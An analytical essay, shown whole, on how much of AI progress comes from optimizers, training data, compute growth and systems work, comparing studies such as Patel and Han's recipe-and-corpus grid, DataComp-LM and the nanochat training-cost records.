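
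Many papers report that a new optimizer reaches the same loss with half as much training as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that much of this advantage comes from poorly tuned baselines. Several of these papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters.

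They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time and repeated the process until nothing improved. They measured each rival's gain by dividing the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss by the amount the rival used. No rival's ratio exceeded 1.4. Muon and SOAP gained the most on the smallest models, but their ratios fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the advantage no longer improved benchmark results, with average scores of 67.0% for Muon and 67.2% for AdamW. The fitted curves implied that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

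Muon's shrinking advantage at larger scales is the opposite of the Transformer's pattern, so a developer who tested Muon only on small models would overestimate its benefit on large ones. The trend may depend on tuning, though. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted each optimizer's best settings from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that settings explain the decline. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, should change as a network grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a compute gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the gain quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong. They also point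 out that such comparisons are sensitive to small differences in loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, as large as the whole advantage.

Later tests do not support the prediction that Muon would fall behind. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again reports a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called Hyperball gains 20% to 30%, and its gain grows with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although both runs used hand-picked settings.

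*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) compared optimizers on models of up to 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion in use for each token, trained on trillions of tokens of text. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens per update, whereas AdamW got worse. Larger batches let a developer spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, a benefit that a count of operations leaves out.

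Operation counts can also understate training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports small paired tests in which Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data. Judged by training time, AdamW won on language, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that keeps this overhead below 10% with a better implementation, so AdamW's lead in that test may not carry over to large developers. But Muon also did worse when the researchers picked its settings at random, which makes it riskier for anyone who can't do much tuning.

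Several large developers have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general survey, lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it, and repeats the claim of a twofold gain. Adoption is evidence that Muon works at scale, but it isn't evidence that Muon saves half the compute. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Muon's success at Moonshot, Kimi's developer, partly to luck, since Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design kept most matrices small and its software happened to divide them among chips in a way that suited Muon.

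If 1.4 is the right figure, it equals about 4% of the 3,360-fold gain on a log scale. Even that improvement may not fully carry over to the fine-tuned models people use. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models with Muon and AdamW, then fine-tuned them. With enough pre-training text, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, and the larger the model, the less text per parameter AdamW needed to overtake Muon. Developers now train many models on far more text per parameter than Chinchilla's rule calls for, and they fine-tune nearly all of them. A lower pre-training loss may therefore overstate a new optimizer's benefit.

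## Experiments that vary the training data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He thinks the label misrepresents what drove progress over the previous three years or so, and he would count algorithms and data separately. He uses "better data" to mean text closer to the tasks people want models to do or, he adds cynically, closer to the tests.

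His main example compares two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits almost all of the difference to its training data. He can name only a few purely algorithmic changes that had a large effect. As further evidence, he notes that two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI laboratories.

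This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Qwen3's training sets are larger as well as better, so part of its lead comes from compute. High spending on data shows that laboratories value it, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls Millidge's argument the best case for data and considers synthetic text its strongest part. He adds that capabilities kept improving over the previous year although training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that need larger training runs. But he isn't convinced by the numbers.

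A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, describes a similar puzzle. Gopher, a 2021 model, matched two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a sentence-completion test while using roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no algorithm that obviously explained the gap. Differences in data are a plausible explanation, but this comparison can't confirm that.

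Millidge suggested fixing the compute and training an older and a newer architecture on older and newer data. About a year later, Patel and Han ran nearly the same experiment.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and differ in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models from scratch on combinations of recipe and corpus at five levels of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

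At each level they varied the model size and looked for the best split between model size and amount of text, judging by loss on held-out text from the same corpus. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and amount of text, then used a fitted formula to set it for other combinations. For OLMo-2 they used the learning rates its developers had published. Each point on their compute curves averages at least three runs with different random seeds.

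They scored the trained models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, they took the older method's score at a given amount of compute and found the least compute the newer method needed to match it.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain at 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
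| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

Patel and Han report that data brought 3.24 times more gain than model recipes, which is data's multiplier of 12.0 divided by the recipes' 3.7. This ratio overstates data's lead, because factors that multiply are better compared on a log scale. On that scale, data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes (log 12.0 / log 3.7), so data gets 66% of the credit and recipes 34%.

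### Why the joint gain is 15 and not 44

Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data. They found a gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. That is hardly more than the gain from data alone. If the gains from the recipe and the data were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold.

Data's share of the gain therefore depends on the order of the changes. If the data changes first, it accounts for 92% of the joint gain in logs, and the new recipe adds a factor of only 1.25. If the recipe changes first, data accounts for 52%. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, assigns 72% to data and 28% to the recipe.

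Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains from the recipe and the corpus as mostly independent. They trained models on all 49 combinations of the two at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. The formula explains 88% of the variance in scores.

These results are compatible because the formula adds points on a test at one level of compute, while the multipliers compare the compute needed to reach one score. The two would match if every combination's score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope. A given number of points would then always correspond to the same factor of compute, and the joint gain would be 44.

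The slopes probably differ. If the 12-fold gain from data holds for the 2019 recipe, that recipe needs only about 8 × 10^17 FLOP with 2025 data to match what the old combination of recipe and data achieved with 10^19. The 2025 recipe may have little advantage at this smaller scale, since the joint figure implies that it lowers the requirement only to about 7 × 10^17. This pattern would appear if newer recipes help more in larger runs, but it could also come from an overlap between the two kinds of gain, or from noise.

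The 88% is also weak evidence about the newest recipe on the newest corpus, because that pair is only one of the 49 combinations and could depart noticeably from the formula without changing the percentage much. Patel and Han trained each combination once, and the remaining 12% of the variance includes both noise and interactions.

### What runs of this size leave out

GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance might differ at that scale. Developers have to choose text carefully for a small model because it has little capacity, but a large model may be able to learn from nearly everything, including text that a strict filter would discard. Strict filtering also leaves less text for developers who already train on far more than Chinchilla's rule recommends for their model's size.

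A different bias makes the experiment understate the contribution of data. A model trained with 10^19 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. The experiment never exhausts the old corpus, so it doesn't measure the benefit of newer corpora being larger. At GPT-3's scale, a developer who had only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than 30 times.

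The choice of test matters too. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources, including scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES. OLMES tests English prose with multiple-choice questions, and much of the Pile is of little help with those. A programming test could have reversed the order. The GPT-NeoX recipe also scored below GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP despite a lower loss on held-out educational text, which suggests that the benchmark scores are noisy.

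Patel and Han think the main value of model research may have been to make larger runs possible, rather than to reduce the compute needed for a given result. In large runs, gradients can explode, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. A method that prevents these failures might not help at 10^19 FLOP but be essential at 10^24.

Patel and Han also warn that their one-standard-deviation error bars understate the uncertainty about recipes, because they tuned only the learning rate in any depth. The corpora are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, so the 12-fold gain does not measure the effect of synthetic text or material that developers paid experts to write.

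### Better filters in larger runs

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, had already run controlled data experiments with up to a thousand times as much compute. They fixed the architecture and training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10^19 FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and varied only the data. All participants can use the same pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their models are scored on the same 53 tests. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments themselves.

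Li and colleagues' best filter was a simple classifier that kept the top 10% of documents. Its effectiveness depended heavily on the examples of good text used to train it. When those examples came from Wikipedia, the language model trained on the filtered data scored 35.7 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. When they came from instruction-style answers and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the resulting model scored 41.0. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

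The resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, beat FineWeb-Edu, a competing corpus of educational web pages. A model trained on 0.14 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline outscored the same model trained on 0.28 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on all three measures, so the better filter reduced the number of tokens needed to match FineWeb-Edu by more than a factor of 2.

Li and colleagues' better-known comparisons are less informative. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the DCLM-Baseline model used fewer than 400. Training a small model for that long means it needs less compute to run for a given quality but more compute to train, and this extra training compute is included in the factor of 6.6. Li and colleagues also report beating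 Llama 2 7B on MMLU by 5 points with a seventh of the compute. But the two models were about level on their 22-test set (48.9 and 49.2), and their model was slightly behind on the full set of 53.

Corpora that did well in small runs generally did well in large ones. Across ten ways of curating data, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion parameters, where runs used almost 300 times the compute. This makes it more likely that newer corpora would keep their lead in runs larger than Patel and Han's, but it isn't evidence that the lead would still be equal to a 12-fold increase in compute.

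In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple studied how much of data "quality" is simply resemblance to the test. They ranked web documents by similarity to the training examples of ten standard benchmarks, kept the closest, and removed any overlap with the test questions. Across more than 500 models trained with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, reaching the same performance took 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times as much with the pool before selection. The models trained on the selected documents did best on the targeted benchmarks but lost some broader capabilities. When the researchers targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten. So matching the test explains part of the gain from filtering, and some of the rest is more general.

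### Whether filtering stops paying

The Apple researchers also found that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. It keeps the top 3% of documents at 10^20 FLOP and, by extrapolation, the top 30% at 10^23.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, go further and argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of many sizes on the raw text and on each version until further training stopped helping. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the raw text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words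 such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

This result applies to developers who have more compute than text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to be trained on them repeatedly. Extrapolating from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on raw text could start to give better results than training on a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly three million times GPT-3's training compute.

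Well short of that point, repeating the filtered text can make up for the text that was removed. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus can beat one pass over a corpus ten times larger, if the training recipe is adjusted for repetition. Filtering therefore probably still helps in today's runs, but its gain shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's grows, so an estimate from small runs is likely to overstate the gain from filtering.

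### Synthetic text

If good text is scarce, a developer can have a language model write more. The model can rephrase web pages in a clearer style or as questions and answers, or it can write new textbook-style material.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When the data budget was large, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. Using a generator larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably improve the training text. The mixtures also became less useful as the trained model grew.

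The factor of 5 to 10 excludes the compute used to generate the text. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator, which needs about 14 billion operations to generate each token. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 6 billion. If a developer used the text once, counting the generator's compute would reduce the gain to roughly 3 to 6. A developer who reuses the text for many models, or for one much larger model, can mostly ignore the generator's compute. The same question arises with the teacher's compute in distillation.

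*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports gains of similar size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's data needed 23 billion tokens to match the same model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus, which is a 7.7-fold gain. The gain over Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic corpus from Nvidia, was 2.7-fold. The advantage in test scores was about as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. These are the company's figures for its own product.

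*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that the improvement from synthetic text levelled off near 300 billion tokens in experiments on mathematics.

| Source | Comparison | Gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | UltraFineWeb over OpenWebText | 12.0 | Benchmarks |
| *BeyondWeb* | Synthetic mixture over RedPajama | 7.7 | Benchmarks |
| *BeyondWeb* | Synthetic mixture over Nemotron-Synth mixture | 2.7 | Benchmarks |
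| Kang and colleagues | One-third rephrased text over raw web text | 5–10 | Loss |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | Benchmark-matched text over DCLM-Baseline | 2.1 | Benchmarks |
| Li and colleagues | DCLM-Baseline over FineWeb-Edu | over 2 | Benchmarks |

As with optimizers, the size of the reported gain depends largely on the baseline. The large gains all come from comparisons with weak or lightly curated corpora, while new methods gain a factor of 2 or 3 over corpora that were already well filtered. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a smaller gain, with FineWeb requiring about 1.5 to 1.6 times the compute of its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, to reach the same projected score.

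### Loss and test scores

Gundlach and colleagues scored architectures by loss, while nearly all of the data experiments used benchmarks. The difference matters because loss depends on the text the model has to predict. If each model predicts held-out text from its own corpus, the test changes along with the training data. Repetitive advertising is easy to predict, so a model trained and tested on a corpus full of it would have a low loss despite being a poor model.

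Testing every model on the same outside text makes the losses comparable, but it favors models trained on similar text. If a developer removes most forum posts from the training data and keeps textbooks, the model may get better at science questions and worse at predicting forum posts. On a sample of ordinary web pages the two effects could cancel, and the measured gain would be close to 1 even if the benchmark gain were several-fold. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier improved benchmark results without lowering loss on supposedly high-quality text. Mohri and colleagues' case against filters rests mainly on loss, so it may understate the filters' value.

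In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved states of models during training. Models trained on the same corpus fell close to a single curve, whatever their size or optimizer. Even switching to Mamba, a design quite unlike the Transformer, hardly moved the curve, but changing the corpus shifted it substantially.

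Loss is a reasonable measure of progress when only the architecture or optimizer changes, because a model with lower loss will also do better on benchmarks. But when the training data changes, two models with the same loss can have very different benchmark scores, and an experiment that records only loss will miss the difference.

Some data gains still show up in loss. Kang and colleagues measured gains by loss on a fixed mixture of outside texts, and Ho and colleagues cite the small GPT-3 model, whose perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell sharply once its training data included Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate for software therefore includes data improvements that help a model predict Wikipedia, but probably misses much of the benefit of better data for answering questions.

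### How far the results fit together

The experiments broadly agree on model recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found that refinements to the early Transformer gave a 1.3- to 2.7-fold gain in small runs. Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from a longer list of changes.

Patel and Han's experiment does not measure the two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' account, which are the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing. Every recipe since GPT-2 is a Transformer, and Patel and Han gave each recipe its best split between model size and amount of training text, which removes any gain from rebalancing. Data can therefore account for most of the gain since 2019 in small runs even though the Transformer accounts for most of the non-data gain since 2012 in large ones.

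A guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives data a smaller lead. Nanochat, a recent model by Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on DataComp-LM's 22 tests at about 1/600 of the cost. The essay suggests that this reduction combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. On a log scale, data would account for 56% of the combined gain from data and learning algorithms. These factors don't come from retraining experiments, but nanochat's code is public, so someone could run such experiments to check them.

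Multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360 by the 12 from data means little, because one factor is based on loss and the other on test scores, they cover different years, and both may change with scale. The product, about 40,000, is therefore weak evidence that data closes the gap to 22,000.

Patel and Han's estimate of the overall pace is harder to reconcile with Ho and colleagues'. Ho and colleagues' estimate is usually summarized as threefold progress a year, which would give a gain of about 730-fold over six years. Patel and Han found a 15-fold gain, even with data included, which is 41% as large on a log scale. They suggest that the rest may come from gains that appear only in larger runs or with longer contexts, and from their choice of benchmarks. They also left out tokenizers and synthetic text. Repeating the same grid of experiments at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP would test whether larger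 runs explain part of the gap, and DataComp-LM shows that experiments of that size are feasible.

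## Better chips, more chips and better use of chips

Training compute for the most advanced language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is faster than most estimates of software progress. Compute growth is also easier to break down, because chips, prices and training times are recorded rather than inferred from a scaling curve.

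### Four terms

The compute of a training run, C, is a product:

C = n × p × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, u is utilization and t is the training time in seconds. For example, Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A cluster of 16,384 H100s running for 60 days at 40% utilization performs about 3.4 × 10^25 operations.

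Epoch AI divided the growth in compute among these terms on a log scale. Among the ten models with the most training compute, additional chips account for about 40% of the growth. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. That leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. The table converts the shares for chip numbers and peak speed into yearly rates, assuming total compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

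| Term | Growth per year | Log share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.7 to 1.9 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.4 (since 2020) | about a third (since 2018) |
| Peak speed per chip | about 1.5 | about a quarter |
| Utilization | 1.1 | 7%, left out of the other shares |

The rows aren't fully consistent. Growth of 1.4-fold a year in training time accounts for only about a fifth of fivefold growth on a log scale, so either runs lengthened faster before 2020 or the other terms have since sped up. The contribution of chip count also depends on which models are included. Its share rises to 48% for the top five models, but Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares a run with 800 chips in 2016 to one with 16,384 in 2024, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

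Compute has not always grown at the same rate either. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters instead of small ones, but it is not confident in this explanation. The trend excludes two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They used so much compute on simulated games that including them would make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

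Training time will probably stop contributing first. A developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond a certain length, a longer run isn't worth it. Epoch AI estimates that limit at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If the other factors kept their pace, fivefold growth would then drop to about 3.6-fold.

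The number of chips in a training run is limited by the world's supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of the computing power used in the largest training runs. Longer runs explain part of the difference, and better utilization may explain a little more. The rest comes from single runs using a growing share of the world's AI chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

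### How much of it was money

More chips and longer runs cost more money. Faster chips do too, so a breakdown by chip count and chip speed doesn't separate better technology from higher spending. To separate them, we need the number of operations per dollar.

Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It measures performance in bit-operations, a unit that gives more weight to operations on numbers with more bits. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar. On a log scale, the higher price accounts for about a third of the performance gain.

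Roughly two-thirds of the growth in physical compute came from higher spending on chip time. With fivefold annual growth in compute, spending accounts for 69% of the growth measured in logs, cheaper operations for 25% and better utilization for 6%. With fourfold growth, the shares are 64%, 29% and 7%. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses rounder figures of 1.5-fold annual growth in compute per dollar and 2.5-fold in investment, which also give investment 69% of the combined growth.

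We can't calculate from these shares how much compute developers would have had if they had spent less. Chip sales pay for the design of the next generation of chips, so some of the improvement in price also depended on that spending.

### What utilization measures

To calculate utilization, researchers divide the operations that training requires, about 6ND, by the number that the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips. A comment under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists some published values:

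| Run or system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The highest value is less than twice the lowest. The commenter, who drafted the list largely with an AI model, concludes that most of the systems work done at large scale only offsets the growing overhead of communication between chips. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1-fold growth a year, though the estimate rests on 22 models and its interval (1.0 to 1.2) extends down to no growth.

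The values are not fully comparable. The 2019 figure is for a single chip, which doesn't have to wait for others, so keeping 16,000 chips at around 40% is much harder than it looks from the table. The Llama 4 figure is relative to the chips' peak speed for 16-bit numbers. An H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers, so if the run used those, its utilization relative to that peak was about 20%.

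### The same operations in less time

Three kinds of systems work have the largest effect on how long a training run takes. None of them changes the FLOP count, which depends only on the number of parameters and tokens.

**Parallel training** divides the work among chips. Developers give different examples to different groups of chips, split large matrices within a group, and sometimes place different layers on different chips. The chips must exchange results at every step. If the software is poor, the chips spend more of their time on these exchanges as the cluster grows, and utilization falls.

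**FlashAttention** reduces how much data moves between the processors and the chip's main memory. Attention compares each token with earlier ones, producing a table that grows with the square of the text's length. Older code wrote the whole table to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory beside the processors, and never stores all of it. Some training setups ran three times as fast, but many gained less because attention is only part of the work. If attention takes 30% of a run's time, making it three times as fast shortens the run by 20%.

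**Lower precision** means storing numbers with fewer digits. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and each still counts as one FLOP. But whole training runs rarely speed up that much. When Karpathy switched most of nanochat's calculations to 8-bit numbers, training time fell by 4.3%. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a log of its fastest training runs, explains that each step became quicker but the model learned slightly less from it.

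Systems work can also make otherwise impractical runs possible. With the original Transformer, long texts took up so much memory that utilization would have fallen almost to zero. Multi-query attention, from 2019, solved the memory problem but made the model somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of what these changes were worth in compute.

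### Counting the same gain twice

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that some estimates count systems work twice. In his example, a developer runs its chips at 60% utilization and then buys more. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops to 40%. Engineers bring it back to 60%, and the developer records this as a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms.

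Suppose the developer had doubled its chips. With utilization back at 60%, the cluster performs twice as many operations per second as before, and this factor of 2 already includes the engineers' work. Multiplying it by a further 1.5 for algorithms would count that work twice and give an incorrect factor of 3.

New chips can lead to the same double counting. Byrnes imagines a new chip that handles lower-precision numbers efficiently, and engineers who cut costs 1.3-fold by getting training to work at that precision. If the estimate of hardware progress already includes the chip's higher peak speed, the 1.3-fold saving should not also count as algorithmic progress.

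Byrnes uses this argument to explain a claim by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes thinks Amodei believes in at least 3,000-fold, because Amodei also wrote that companies regularly find small improvements, sometimes twofold ones, and occasionally tenfold ones. Three tenfold improvements alone would multiply to 1,000-fold.

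Byrnes can't find gains anywhere near that size. Apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla rebalancing, he credits learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He attributes about threefold to mixture of experts and less than 1.5-fold to the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and guesses twofold for everything they left out. Systems work can't make up the difference, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. On fixed hardware, he thinks systems work might bring a 20-fold gain over a careless first implementation, but perhaps only threefold over one that engineers have already worked on for some months. He therefore suspects that Amodei counts some of the gain from systems work twice. Byrnes also says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

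Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- Amodei gave four as the rate today, not the average since 2018. Research staff have grown, so progress may have sped up. Byrnes reworded his argument but doubts that the rate rose much, since the easiest improvements would have come first.
- Amodei may have been including better data, and at least one published account of his "compute multipliers" reads them that way. Byrnes replies that Amodei's wording doesn't suggest it.
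- Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few inventions, and recent models use dozens of others. Hans Gundlach answered that their study stops in mid-2023 and that later inventions are outside its scope.
- Hardware and systems work are hard to separate, because engineers have to adapt the software to each new chip. Methods that use 8-bit numbers are of little use on a graphics chip from 2018.

Amodei's estimate also has a simpler reading. He starts from a 2020 result of 1.68-fold a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. He remarks that this leaves out efficiency and hardware, then gives his guess of four. If he meant to include those, the four covers cheaper chips and better utilization as well as software. Dividing it by 1.49 and 1.1 leaves about 2.4-fold a year for software, a little below the usual threefold estimate. On this reading Amodei made no error, but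 multiplying his figure by the growth of physical compute would count hardware gains twice.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this double counting. They multiply growth factors of 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for software to get about tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Their software factor comes from studies that count operations, so it excludes systems work and chip improvements. Using Amodei's factor of 4 instead could count both twice.

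Byrnes is right about the accounting, whatever Amodei meant. But the engineers' work was important even though utilization did not rise on net. Without it, developers would have got much less out of their larger clusters, and some of the growth attributed to spending in the records would not have happened.

### From $43,000 to $73

The nanochat project can be used to follow one result through all of these factors. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000, for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 per chip per hour. In January 2026 he trained a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on DataComp-LM's set of 22 tests. Training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which cost about $73 to rent. The cost of reaching GPT-2's score therefore fell about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year.

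Byrnes's tentative split of the 600, given earlier, looks like this in log shares:

| Factor | Multiplier | Log share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Estimated trend of 30% a year |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Guess |
| Systems work | 2.5 | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | Guess |

Only the hardware factor starts from a measurement, and it measures a general trend rather than the prices of these chips. The four factors multiply to exactly 600, so at least one must have been calculated from the total and the other factors.

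The hardware factor depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Growth of 30% a year compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years, while Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% compounds to 16. At the higher rate, hardware would get 44% of the credit, and the other three factors would account for a 37-fold gain instead of a 100-fold one.

Rental prices allow a more direct check. A TPU v3 chip had a peak of about 123 trillion operations per second, an eighth of an H100's, and an H100 now rents for about $3 an hour. If OpenAI paid $8 an hour for each chip, peak operations became 21 times cheaper. But Google's cloud service rented these chips in boards of four for about $8 an hour. If the "32 chips" were 32 boards, the hardware factor is 5.4, close to Byrnes's 6. If they were single chips at a quarter of the price, the original run cost only about $11,000 and the total reduction is about 150-fold.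 It seems more likely that they were boards, but Karpathy's sources for the 2019 run are a Reddit thread and a model card, so the $43,000 is far from certain.

We can also test the systems factor. nanochat's January run performed 4.33 × 10^19 operations in 10,949 seconds, or 50% utilization. A factor of 2.5 from utilization alone would mean that OpenAI ran at 20% in 2019. That is possible, but one commenter, objecting to a tenfold estimate for systems work, pointed out that TPUs are known for high utilization. We could separate the systems factor from the combined effect of algorithms and data if OpenAI had published the number of operations that GPT-2's training took.

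The comparison also favours the newer model, because Karpathy tuned nanochat to pass GPT-2's score and stop training there. OpenAI was not trying to reach a particular score as cheaply as possible, and this set of tests didn't exist in 2019.

### The records since January

The cost has continued to fall. The table lists nanochat's records, all set on the same type of machine, so cheaper hardware did not contribute to them. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes software projects, lists the last record.

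| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | – | – |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 8-bit numbers | 1.04 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches | 1.05 |
| 4 March | 2.02 | New training text | 1.37 |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Tuning by AI agents | 1.12 |
| 14 March | 1.65 | More tuning by AI agents | 1.09 |

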